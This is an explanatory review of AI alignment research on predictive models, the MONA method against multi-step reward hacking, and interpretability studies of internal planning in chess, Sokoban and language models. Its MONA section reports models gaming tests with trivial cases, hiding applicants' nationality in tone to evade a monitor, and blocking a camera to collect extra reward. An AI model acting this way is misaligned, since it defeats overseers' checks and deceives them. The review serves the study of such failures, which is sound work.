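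They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world end up as text on the internet and then as training data. A prompt gives the model what the camera has already recorded. If the prompt describes a researcher starting a project, and the user asks for her report a year later, the model has to infer what she probably did during that year.

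Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor makes each output the best prediction it can, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They say such a system wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would. A scaffold that carries out each action the model predicts will do roughly what that agent would have done. For example, an email that a model writes as a con artist can defraud its reader even if the con artist doesn't exist.

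Users may not know whom the model is predicting, because they can only give it observations, and it infers what caused them. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. One with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake.

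The problem gets worse when users ask for superhuman work. Suppose a model predicts that AIs will write 5% of the research papers published in some future year, and that an AI's paper will be 20 times as likely as a person's to contain a certain breakthrough. If a user asks for a paper with that breakthrough, the chance that the predicted author is an AI rises from 5% to 51%. The model may then predict what that AI would write, including anything the AI would add to serve its own ends.

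Hubinger and colleagues therefore want users to choose prompts that point towards trustworthy human authors. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. The approach is unlikely to produce work far beyond that level, because the more a piece of work exceeds what people can do, the less likely it is that a person wrote it.

Predicting an agent may also require search. A model that predicts a chess champion's next move needs some way to find good moves, whether it compares them at run time or learned them in training. It may even need methods that the author of a text never used. For example, some web pages print a *hash*, a scrambled version of a password, followed by the password itself. The author only had to scramble the password, but a model that reads the hash first has to unscramble it to predict what comes next, which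 is much harder. The model could search intensively for the password without having any use for it. But a model that recalled a fraudster's usual phrases without any search could do harm if a program sent them to people.

### Schemers among the hypotheses

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that even an ideal predictor could be dangerous because of the hypotheses it considers. The predictor in his argument considers every program that could have generated its data, and halves a program's initial weight for each additional bit of length. Some short programs describe entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that someone was using such a predictor and decide to influence it. They would make their universe output correct predictions until a false one would get them something they wanted.

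Suppose the shortest honest program that fits the data is 1,000 bits long, while a program containing such schemers is 990 bits long. The schemers' program starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. If both programs predict exactly equally well, more data won't change this ratio. When the schemers finally give a false answer, their program will have about 99.9% of the two programs' combined weight.

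Nobody knows whether programs with schemers would be shorter, because they have to specify both a universe and which part of it to read as predictions. No real computer could run a universe, so the problem could affect a practical predictor only in some version that needs less computation, in which an inner process that plans is a compact way to account for the data.

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues reply that the Bayesian posterior can include models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because it has no goal that its answers could serve. They add that if a malicious agent became the dominant explanation of the data, people could find this out by asking the system for its explanations. The guardrail would also withhold more answers, because a hypothesis that describes the agent accurately also predicts the harm it will do.

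That reply works well for an agent that a hypothesis describes as part of the world, such as a hacker who has caused a series of power cuts. It works less well for Christiano's schemers, because they would control the predictions. On the one question where they planned to do harm, they would predict that no harm would follow. LawZero's safety theorem wouldn't reveal this either, because it measures how dangerous a Predictor is using the posterior, which the schemers would have distorted.

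Bengio and colleagues make two other assumptions that bear on the problem. They expect mechanisms that could carry out a difficult harmful plan to occupy a small part of the space of possible models. But this prior favours short programs, so one short program can outweigh a huge number of long ones. They also require future events to follow mechanisms that were already at work in the past. This requirement excludes a program that starts giving false answers on a certain date. It arguably doesn't exclude a scheming program that has always followed a policy of lying when lying is advantageous, but has not yet had occasion to lie.

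Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the harm comes from something that searches for outcomes. He challenges the hope that engineers can keep such a search out of a system by training it only to predict.

### Search that looks one step ahead

A program that searches for formal proofs can run for years without searching over anything outside mathematics, and even Yudkowsky thought people might build a superhuman one that wasn't agentic. A checker accepts or rejects each proof, and no action in the outside world would change its verdict on a given formula. Most useful tasks have no such checker, so people have to judge the work.

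In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) study how to limit search in these tasks. They want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want, especially when the hack takes several steps.

Because ordinary RL credits an early action with the rewards that follow it, it can strengthen an action that makes cheating possible later. MONA counts only the reward for the current step, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task:

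- ordinary RL: reward now + all later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now.

A system trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, because the overseer looks ahead. But training only strengthens steps whose purpose the overseer can see in advance. If the system thinks of a plan the overseer doesn't understand, it gets no extra reward for starting it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that had to write tests for a programming problem and then code that passed them. It earned rewards for tests that were valid and correct, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. Suppose that thorough tests and easy tests each earn 1 point, and that the code then earns 0.6 points on the thorough tests and 1 point on the easy ones. Ordinary RL adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.6. MONA leaves the code's reward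 out when it scores the tests, so both kinds earn 1 point and it favours neither. If the overseer adds 0.1 points for good coverage, MONA favours thorough tests, while ordinary RL still favours easy ones by 2 to 1.7.

The researchers trained the model ten times with each method. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that trivial code would pass. It earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code. Because Gemini could already program well, the researchers had to make room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

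In another task, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always gave the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A second copy of the model monitored the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its descriptions. It described the same finances more critically if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh, and it then made better decisions than was possible without knowing her nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. Under MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

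The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and ordinary RL still taught the model to hide nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training on later rewards can produce a hidden code than that monitoring leads to one.

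The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. But it could push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both. If delivering one box takes 10 moves and the trick takes 25, the scores are 0.90 and 1.75. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned the trick, while agents trained one step at a time with good approval did not.

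### What the overseer still has to get right

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. The model in the programming task could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The model also has a reason to influence the person who approves the current step. Yudkowsky asked Ngo what criterion selects the plans people see, and that question therefore applies to each step. LawZero's rule against training on human approval would also prevent it from using MONA for its Predictor.

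Farquhar and colleagues reply that a single step is easier to check than a long plan. Each step has to be small enough for an overseer to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

The approval also has to come from the overseer's own judgement of the plan. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based their approval of each rewritten application on how well a fixed copy of the model then decided on the loan. The system being trained still learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy picked up on it. The same could happen if overseers relied on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack. An accurate forecast would make the training less safe, because the overseer would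 be rewarding plans they don't understand.

Training another model to give the approval makes this harder to avoid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) builds an artificial overseer for the grid from two learned models. One estimates how likely a move is to belong to the intended behaviour, the other estimates how likely it is to belong to the hack, and the difference between the two estimates is used as the approval. Researchers can produce examples of the hack to train on in a grid, but MONA was attractive partly because it should work against hacks nobody has thought of.

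### Whether the ability to optimise brings the habit

MONA changes what training rewards, but a model may also have tendencies that come from other sources. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue a hack over several steps even though RL gives it no incentive to. It therefore matters whether a system that can pursue distant goals will habitually do so.

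Being able to pursue goals differs from having one goal that shapes everything one does. A surgeon can plan an eight-hour operation and deal with whatever goes wrong without also trying to gain control of the hospital. Superhuman research probably requires a system that can work towards difficult results and get round obstacles, but it doesn't obviously require one that pushes as hard as it can towards a single result in every situation.

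Some alignment researchers think a system that could search but had no lasting goals would be unstable. If it sought accurate results in one session and praise in the next, it would keep undoing its own work. Long projects need some goals that last, and a system that is good at removing obstacles might come to treat its other, conflicting goals as obstacles. Training would also favor lasting goals, since inconsistent systems finish fewer projects.

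This is a good reason to expect a system to become consistent within a project, but it is weaker evidence of what the system will do after the project ends. Training on finished projects could just as well produce a system that reliably does the assigned work and then stops. The outcome depends on whether training rewards effects beyond the project, and on how the system generalises from what it was rewarded for.

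Goals that change with the situation may give little protection. If a system spends a week pursuing a harmful goal with superhuman skill, a change of goal the week after doesn't help the people it has already harmed. To be safe, the system has to limit how far it goes in pursuing any goal, including goals it has only briefly.

### Pressure for longer horizons

Even if short-horizon systems are safe, developers may not be content with them. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players until they understood it after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. A medical research system trained this way might miss treatments for the same reason.

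The loss grows with the length of the task. Suppose a project has 30 steps that must all be right, and an overseer recognises the right option 90% of the time. If training makes the system choose whatever the overseer prefers, it completes the project correctly 4% of the time. An overseer who is right 99% of the time raises this to 74%. Training on the finished result could in principle correct the overseer's mistakes, given enough attempts, so developers who want the project done have a reason to extend the horizon.

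The grid experiment shows the same pressure on a small scale. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, and longer horizons made the camera trick more likely. Even with a lot of noise, they could find horizons at which the agent performed well without cheating. But they knew the trick and could check for it. Developers who extended the horizon of a superhuman system might notice only that its measured performance had improved.

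Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intend it for later systems whose reward hacking people would miss. By then, developers would have to give up performance they could measure to avoid harms they might never see, perhaps while competitors did not. Gwern similarly argues that people won't stick with tools when agents work better.

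The pressure is weaker when people can check partial results. If the chemist can test each of her twelve steps separately, she can train a system one step at a time and lose little. But if she can judge an early choice only by the finished drug, she has to reward that choice based on its outcome or rely on someone who can predict the outcome.

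## Whether trained networks search internally

Yudkowsky expects training on hard problems to produce general machinery for choosing plans by their results. LawZero hopes to train a Predictor without any such machinery. Researchers can partly check these expectations by looking inside existing networks. The most detailed studies so far are of small networks that play games.

### What would count as finding a search

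To investigate whether a neural network searches internally, researchers can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes while handling an input, and overwrite them to see what changes. Observing its behavior isn't enough, just as watching a taxi doesn't reveal whether its driver compared several routes or already knew the way.

If a network searches through future states, its activations should represent states or moves from more than one possible future, and the network should act on whichever future looks best. If researchers alter a represented future, the network's output should change to match.

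None of these signs is enough by itself. Researchers usually look for represented futures with a *probe*, a small program trained to read a fact from the network's activations. But a probe may compute the fact itself rather than find it in the network, so its accuracy means little until researchers compare it with the accuracy of a probe trained on an untrained network or on the raw input. The network may also represent a future move without using it. Following one line of play is only *look-ahead*. A chess player who notices that her opponent will recapture if she takes a pawn has looked ahead, but she hasn't searched until she compares taking the pawn with another move.

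### Grandmaster chess without search code

The strongest chess engines run explicit code that searches through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without such code. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these 15.3 billion estimates from the board.

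A short program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable, and that programs may take better advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes than people do.

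By the definition used here, the short program does search, because it compares about 30 legal moves and keeps the best. But it looks only one move deep and relies on the network to score each move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to name the best move directly, which removes the comparison. In one test, such a network solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network of the same size that scored each move. They attribute much of the gap to the fact that this method yields less training data.

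Stockfish therefore did most of the searching before the game began. This is amortised search on a large scale, but it doesn't fully replace search at run time. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, combines a network with explicit search. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, one of Leela's networks was rated 2418 on its own, and Leela was rated 2858 when it also ran 400 simulations per move. With a 440-point lead, the searching version should score about 93% against the network alone. The top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though these come from a list of chess engines and aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

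The DeepMind network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, although it could steer towards a win from almost any position. When several moves had a predicted win chance near 100%, it chose among them almost at random. In one game it passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it might start one winning plan and then switch to another, and sometimes it drew or even lost. The researchers added a rule that let Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all looked overwhelmingly good.

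### Looking ahead inside Leela

Ruoss and colleagues showed that a network can play chess well without a programmed deep search, but they didn't establish what the network computes to get from the board position to its answer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies that question in one of Leela's networks, with Leela's explicit search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test which squares affect a decision.

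The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker network could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who looked only at the first move would see a lost knight. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

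The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time. Overwriting the layer-10 activations for the square where White's second move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most sensitive of the other squares lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to cut 50% to 37%. This comparison leaves out the changed square and the square where the first move lands, because both have an obvious connection to the answer.

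They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. The network computes about 1.5 million numbers that control how information flows between squares. Setting just one of them to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe was 92% accurate at predicting the square where the player's second move would land, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

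These results are compatible with those of Ruoss and colleagues, who left out search code but didn't rule out search or look-ahead inside the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that the two networks are similar in design and strength, so the DeepMind network may have learned to look ahead too. Ruoss and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this by comparing networks of equal size but different depth. Networks with two and four layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of the puzzles, while those with eight and 16 solved 79.5% and 81.3%. More layers allow more steps of calculation, but those steps may not involve look-ahead.

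Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead. They followed a single line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

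### Comparing one move with another

Later studies of Leela's networks come closer to showing that the networks compare alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several sequences of moves. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

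In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network. For each position, they identified the 100 internal features that most affected the probability of the network's top move, and the 100 that most affected that of its second-ranked move. On average, only 7% of the features in either group were in both. Removing an early feature usually affected later features in the same group much more than those in the other. The network therefore seems to evaluate rival moves largely in parallel.

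A network can evaluate moves in parallel without searching through their consequences. Its last layer computes a separate score for each legal move, much as an image classifier scores each label without planning anything. To show that the network searches, researchers would have to find that it represents where each move leads and scores one move higher because it evaluates the result as better. Cruz's evidence that the network represents several lines of play points in that direction, but it doesn't show how the network chooses between them.

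One position that Lin and colleagues analysed shows how far the network is from systematic search. White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, and any program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found this. The network gave the move a probability of 28.8% and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture that didn't end the game. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. They traced the low initial probability to features that gave too much weight to White's defensive needs.

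*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the tests of Jenner and colleagues to what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors (roughly, ingrained preferences) override look-ahead. A network can thus contain a look-ahead mechanism without acting on its results.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

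The strongest evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent trained by *model-free* RL, which means that its designers gave it no world model to plan with and rewards alone shaped its choice of moves.

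Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes on the activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

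The agent built several of these routes at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box should go to which target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then altered its activations to represent the long route as the plan. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved 98.8% of levels by the long route when the choice was where to walk, and 80.6% when it was where to push a box. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

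Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such an agent plans. They studied a separately trained network of the same design and found the main mechanisms again in four more networks. The network has 96 *channels*, each storing one number for every square. In many of these, called path channels, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will later leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what 59 of the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

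The planning works roughly as follows:

- The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
- Learned connections extend each piece by one square at a time, which requires knowing where a push will move a box.
- Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
- Where two paths compete for a box, each suppresses the other until the one with the higher numbers wins.

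This is close to the definition of search. The network generates candidate paths, uses the numbers along them as scores, and keeps the path that scores best. It has also learned part of a world model that its designers never provided. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that inner optimisers that act as agents exist, and that their network is one.

The network's criterion also differs slightly from the one used in training. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so training favoured short paths. But the path channels don't represent length. The network usually picks the shorter path because that path connects a box with a target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is a small example of Hubinger and colleagues' worry that a learned criterion might match the intended one only in ordinary conditions.

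Nothing in these findings suggests that the agent has goals beyond the board. Bush and colleagues found that its network still formed plans for pushing boxes in levels from which they had removed the agent. A system that planned based on its own abilities and situation would have taken the agent's absence into account. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a general agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

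### A rhyme chosen before the line

Plans are harder to find in language models, because their task has no board on which to look for them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended with "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it began the second line. It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word, it often wrote a line that led up to that word instead.

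The study meets two of the conditions for search quite well, since the model represented a future word and changed the whole line when that word changed. The study also found more than one candidate word, but didn't show that the model scored each one by how good a line it would make. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the study's explanations hold only for the prompts it tested, whereas an analysis of a network's connections applies to every input.

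A model could learn this kind of planning by imitation. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so a model that predicts their lines does better if it guesses the rhyme early. That would fit Byrnes's account, in which language models get most of their competence from human text. But companies also train such models in other ways before release, so the experiment can't show that prediction alone was enough to produce the planning. Either way, the plan covers one line of verse. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether today's AI agents pursue a goal internally when they appear to reason.

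### From competence to a world model, but not back

The Sokoban agent learned how boxes move because its task required it, much as the theorem of Richens and colleagues would suggest. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Sokoban, because it also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

An observer can infer the rules of an agent's environment from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a robot can try a door as often as it likes, and the door has a 30% chance of opening on each try. An observer who doesn't know this probability lets the robot choose between two goals, having the door open at most r times in 20 tries or having it open more than r times. The robot's actions show which goal it is pursuing.

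If r is 5, a flawless robot bets on "more than 5", because that has a 58% chance. If r is 6, it bets on "at most 6", which has a 61% chance. An observer who sees the robot switch bets between r = 5 and r = 6 can conclude that the door opens with a probability between 28% and 33%. With more tries, the range gets narrower. By repeating this for every action and every pair of states, the observer can reconstruct the rules of the whole environment without looking inside the robot.

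The proof assumes that the agent's failure rate stays below some limit on every goal used in the test. Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents that broke this assumption and failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer chains of goals.

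The theorem shows what information an agent's choices contain, but not how the agent makes them. An observer could reconstruct the environment just as well from a table listing the best action for every goal and history as from a planner, although looking up an action in the table involves no comparison of alternatives. Richens and colleagues state that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

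The theorem also does not support the converse, that a system must be an agent to understand its environment, which is the claim that would count against LawZero's design.

Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem could help with safety by letting people extract an accurate world model from an agent whose environment they don't understand. The extracted model would give them understanding without goals, but somebody would have to build the capable agent first.

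### Measuring goals from behaviour

Because any behaviour fits some goal, researchers have looked for ways to measure how well a goal explains what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two tunnels, one of which has cheese at the end. Assuming random choice, we would give each of its choices a probability of 50%. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the assumption that it seeks cheese predicts every choice, which is a gain of one bit per choice. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the gain is

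1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

If it goes there half the time, the gain is zero. A bottle cap scores zero on any goal because it has no alternatives to choose from.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given. They test each ability a task requires separately, then compare the model's performance on the whole task with what those abilities would allow. Most of the models they tested did not make full use of their abilities.

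Both measures depend on behaviour, so neither can distinguish a search from a lookup table that produces the same behaviour. They are still useful to an overseer, who may care more about whether a system will keep steering towards an outcome than about how it does so. But the overseer has to guess which goals to test for, and a goal that the system pursues only in rare circumstances won't show up in its ordinary choices.

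### When training should produce a search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect training to produce an inner optimiser in some cases and stored responses in others. Search generalises better when a system must handle many different situations. A search procedure can also be much shorter to describe than a list of good responses, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Search is also easier to learn for a network that can save intermediate results. But search takes time when the system runs, so a limit on computation favours stored responses.

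Suppose a map has 1,000 towns and 20 bridges, any of which may be closed. A table with the best route between every two towns needs about a million entries if all the bridges are open. A table that also covers every combination of closed bridges needs about a trillion. A program that searches the map needs only the roads, the list of closed bridges and a few lines of code. Training could also produce something between a table and a search, such as a rule to take the motorway unless a bridge on it is closed.

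The findings from games fit this account fairly well. Sokoban levels vary widely, and the agent that learned to search can carry half-finished plans from one step to the next. It often pauses before it acts, and its plans change faster during these pauses. Chess positions vary too, but Leela's network has to choose a move after 15 layers and can't take longer over a hard position. Researchers have found partial look-ahead in that network, competing with learned habits. The two cases also differ in the game, the training and the size of the network, so we can't tell from them which factor made the difference. Researchers also chose these games because they reward planning, so we can't infer from the results how common internal search is in other tasks.

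According to Jenner and colleagues, this version of Leela's network learned to predict the results of searches that an earlier version had run. It learned to look ahead even though its own moves didn't affect the answers it was scored on. LawZero should therefore expect a Predictor trained on fixed data to develop some look-ahead too, at least about the events it has to predict. That would not by itself give the Predictor a reason to influence those events. LawZero's argument about inner optimisers requires only that look-ahead rarely comes with a goal that distorts the answers.

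None of these studies has found machinery as general as Yudkowsky expects. The Sokoban network's mechanism extends paths square by square, which would be useless for choosing a rhyme. To show that a model has a general search, researchers would have to show that the same components compare options when it writes verse, plans an experiment and negotiates a price. To show that the search serves one goal, they would have to alter a single representation of that goal and see the choices change in all three tasks. If they found such a representation, they might also be able to redirect the search.

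Existing methods may not be good enough to find a general search in a large model even if there is one. Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect all 96 channels of a small network by hand, and they still couldn't interpret 21 of them. The fact that no one has found a general search is therefore only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, though anyone who claims that competence brings one with it still has to produce an example.

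## Whether training for reward adds understanding

Studies of a network's activations can show whether it plans, but not whether it needed rewards to learn what it knows. To find that out, researchers start with a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. They train a copy of it further with RL and compare the two. Most of these studies use mathematics or programming problems, because a program can check the answers and reward the copy for each correct one.

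The RL-trained copy usually gets more answers right on the first attempt, and researchers disagree about why. It may understand things that the base model doesn't, as Byrnes and Sutton would expect. Or it may only be more reliable at problems that the base model already solved sometimes.

### One attempt or 256

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

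Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them in 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But given 64 attempts, the base model has a 96% chance of solving each problem, while the RL-trained model solves only the first, for a pass@64 of 50%. The base model has the higher pass@k from 14 attempts onwards.

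Yue and colleagues found this crossover in several families of models, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had answered 25 of the hardest grade-school problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning.

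If RL only brings out abilities the model already learned from prediction, the case for separating understanding from goals is stronger. Engineers could leave the base model unchanged and run the search in a scaffold that people can read, which would request 256 answers and keep one that passes a check. Choosing one answer from 256 supplies at most eight bits of selection, about as many as RL adds in Byrnes's made-up figures for a proof.

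Sampling many answers from a model only works if something can check them. A doctor who gets 256 explanations of a disease, one of them right, hasn't learned much unless she can tell which one it is. If the model can't tell either, saying that it understands the disease is generous. A model that is right once in 256 attempts only partly meets the working standard for understanding, which is being able to explain, predict and answer new questions.

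Yue and colleagues did find that *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole curve. The stronger model in their test, DeepSeek-R1, had itself gone through large-scale RL. The small model's new abilities may have come from that RL or from what DeepSeek-R1 had learned before it.

### When unsolved problems become solvable

In a common form of RL, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes answers that earn more reward than the group's average more likely and those that earn less reward less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that if every answer is wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*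 (2026), cites a proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers.

That condition is stricter than it sounds. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of eight answers has about a 4% chance of including a correct one. Among 1,000 such problems, about 39 will give the model a correct answer to learn from, and what it learns may help it solve the rest.

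Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found signs of this. Some problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable early in RL. But a larger number of other problems became unsolvable as training continued, so the total number of solvable problems still fell. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

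They then trained only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. In their version of RL, a wrong answer scored −1 instead of being compared with the group, so the model could still learn what not to write. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult tests. Some of the newly solved problems in the first experiment may have been luck, since a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256. The second experiment's results are harder to explain by luck. The total can therefore fall, as Yue and colleagues found, even when the model has learned to solve some new problems.

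Other studies found that RL raised the whole pass@k curve. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers reported in *ProRL* that after more than 2,000 steps of RL, a small model could solve problems that its base model never solved at any number of attempts tested. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to a one-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining. At an early point, RL raised both its pass@32 and its pass@1 on grade-school problems, the latter from about 2% to about 18%. When they first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They concluded that the imitation had narrowed what the model would try. That can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because they also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments.

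Cai and colleagues raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of what a model could solve, showed it a teacher's solutions to about twenty of them, and then applied RL. Some of the gain may come from the teacher, but ordinary distillation uses far more than the sixty or so solutions each model saw.

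### Combining steps

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that nobody can say whether RL creates new abilities without specifying what the base model can already do. The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. Applying F to 12345 gives 23451, and applying G to that gives 53451.

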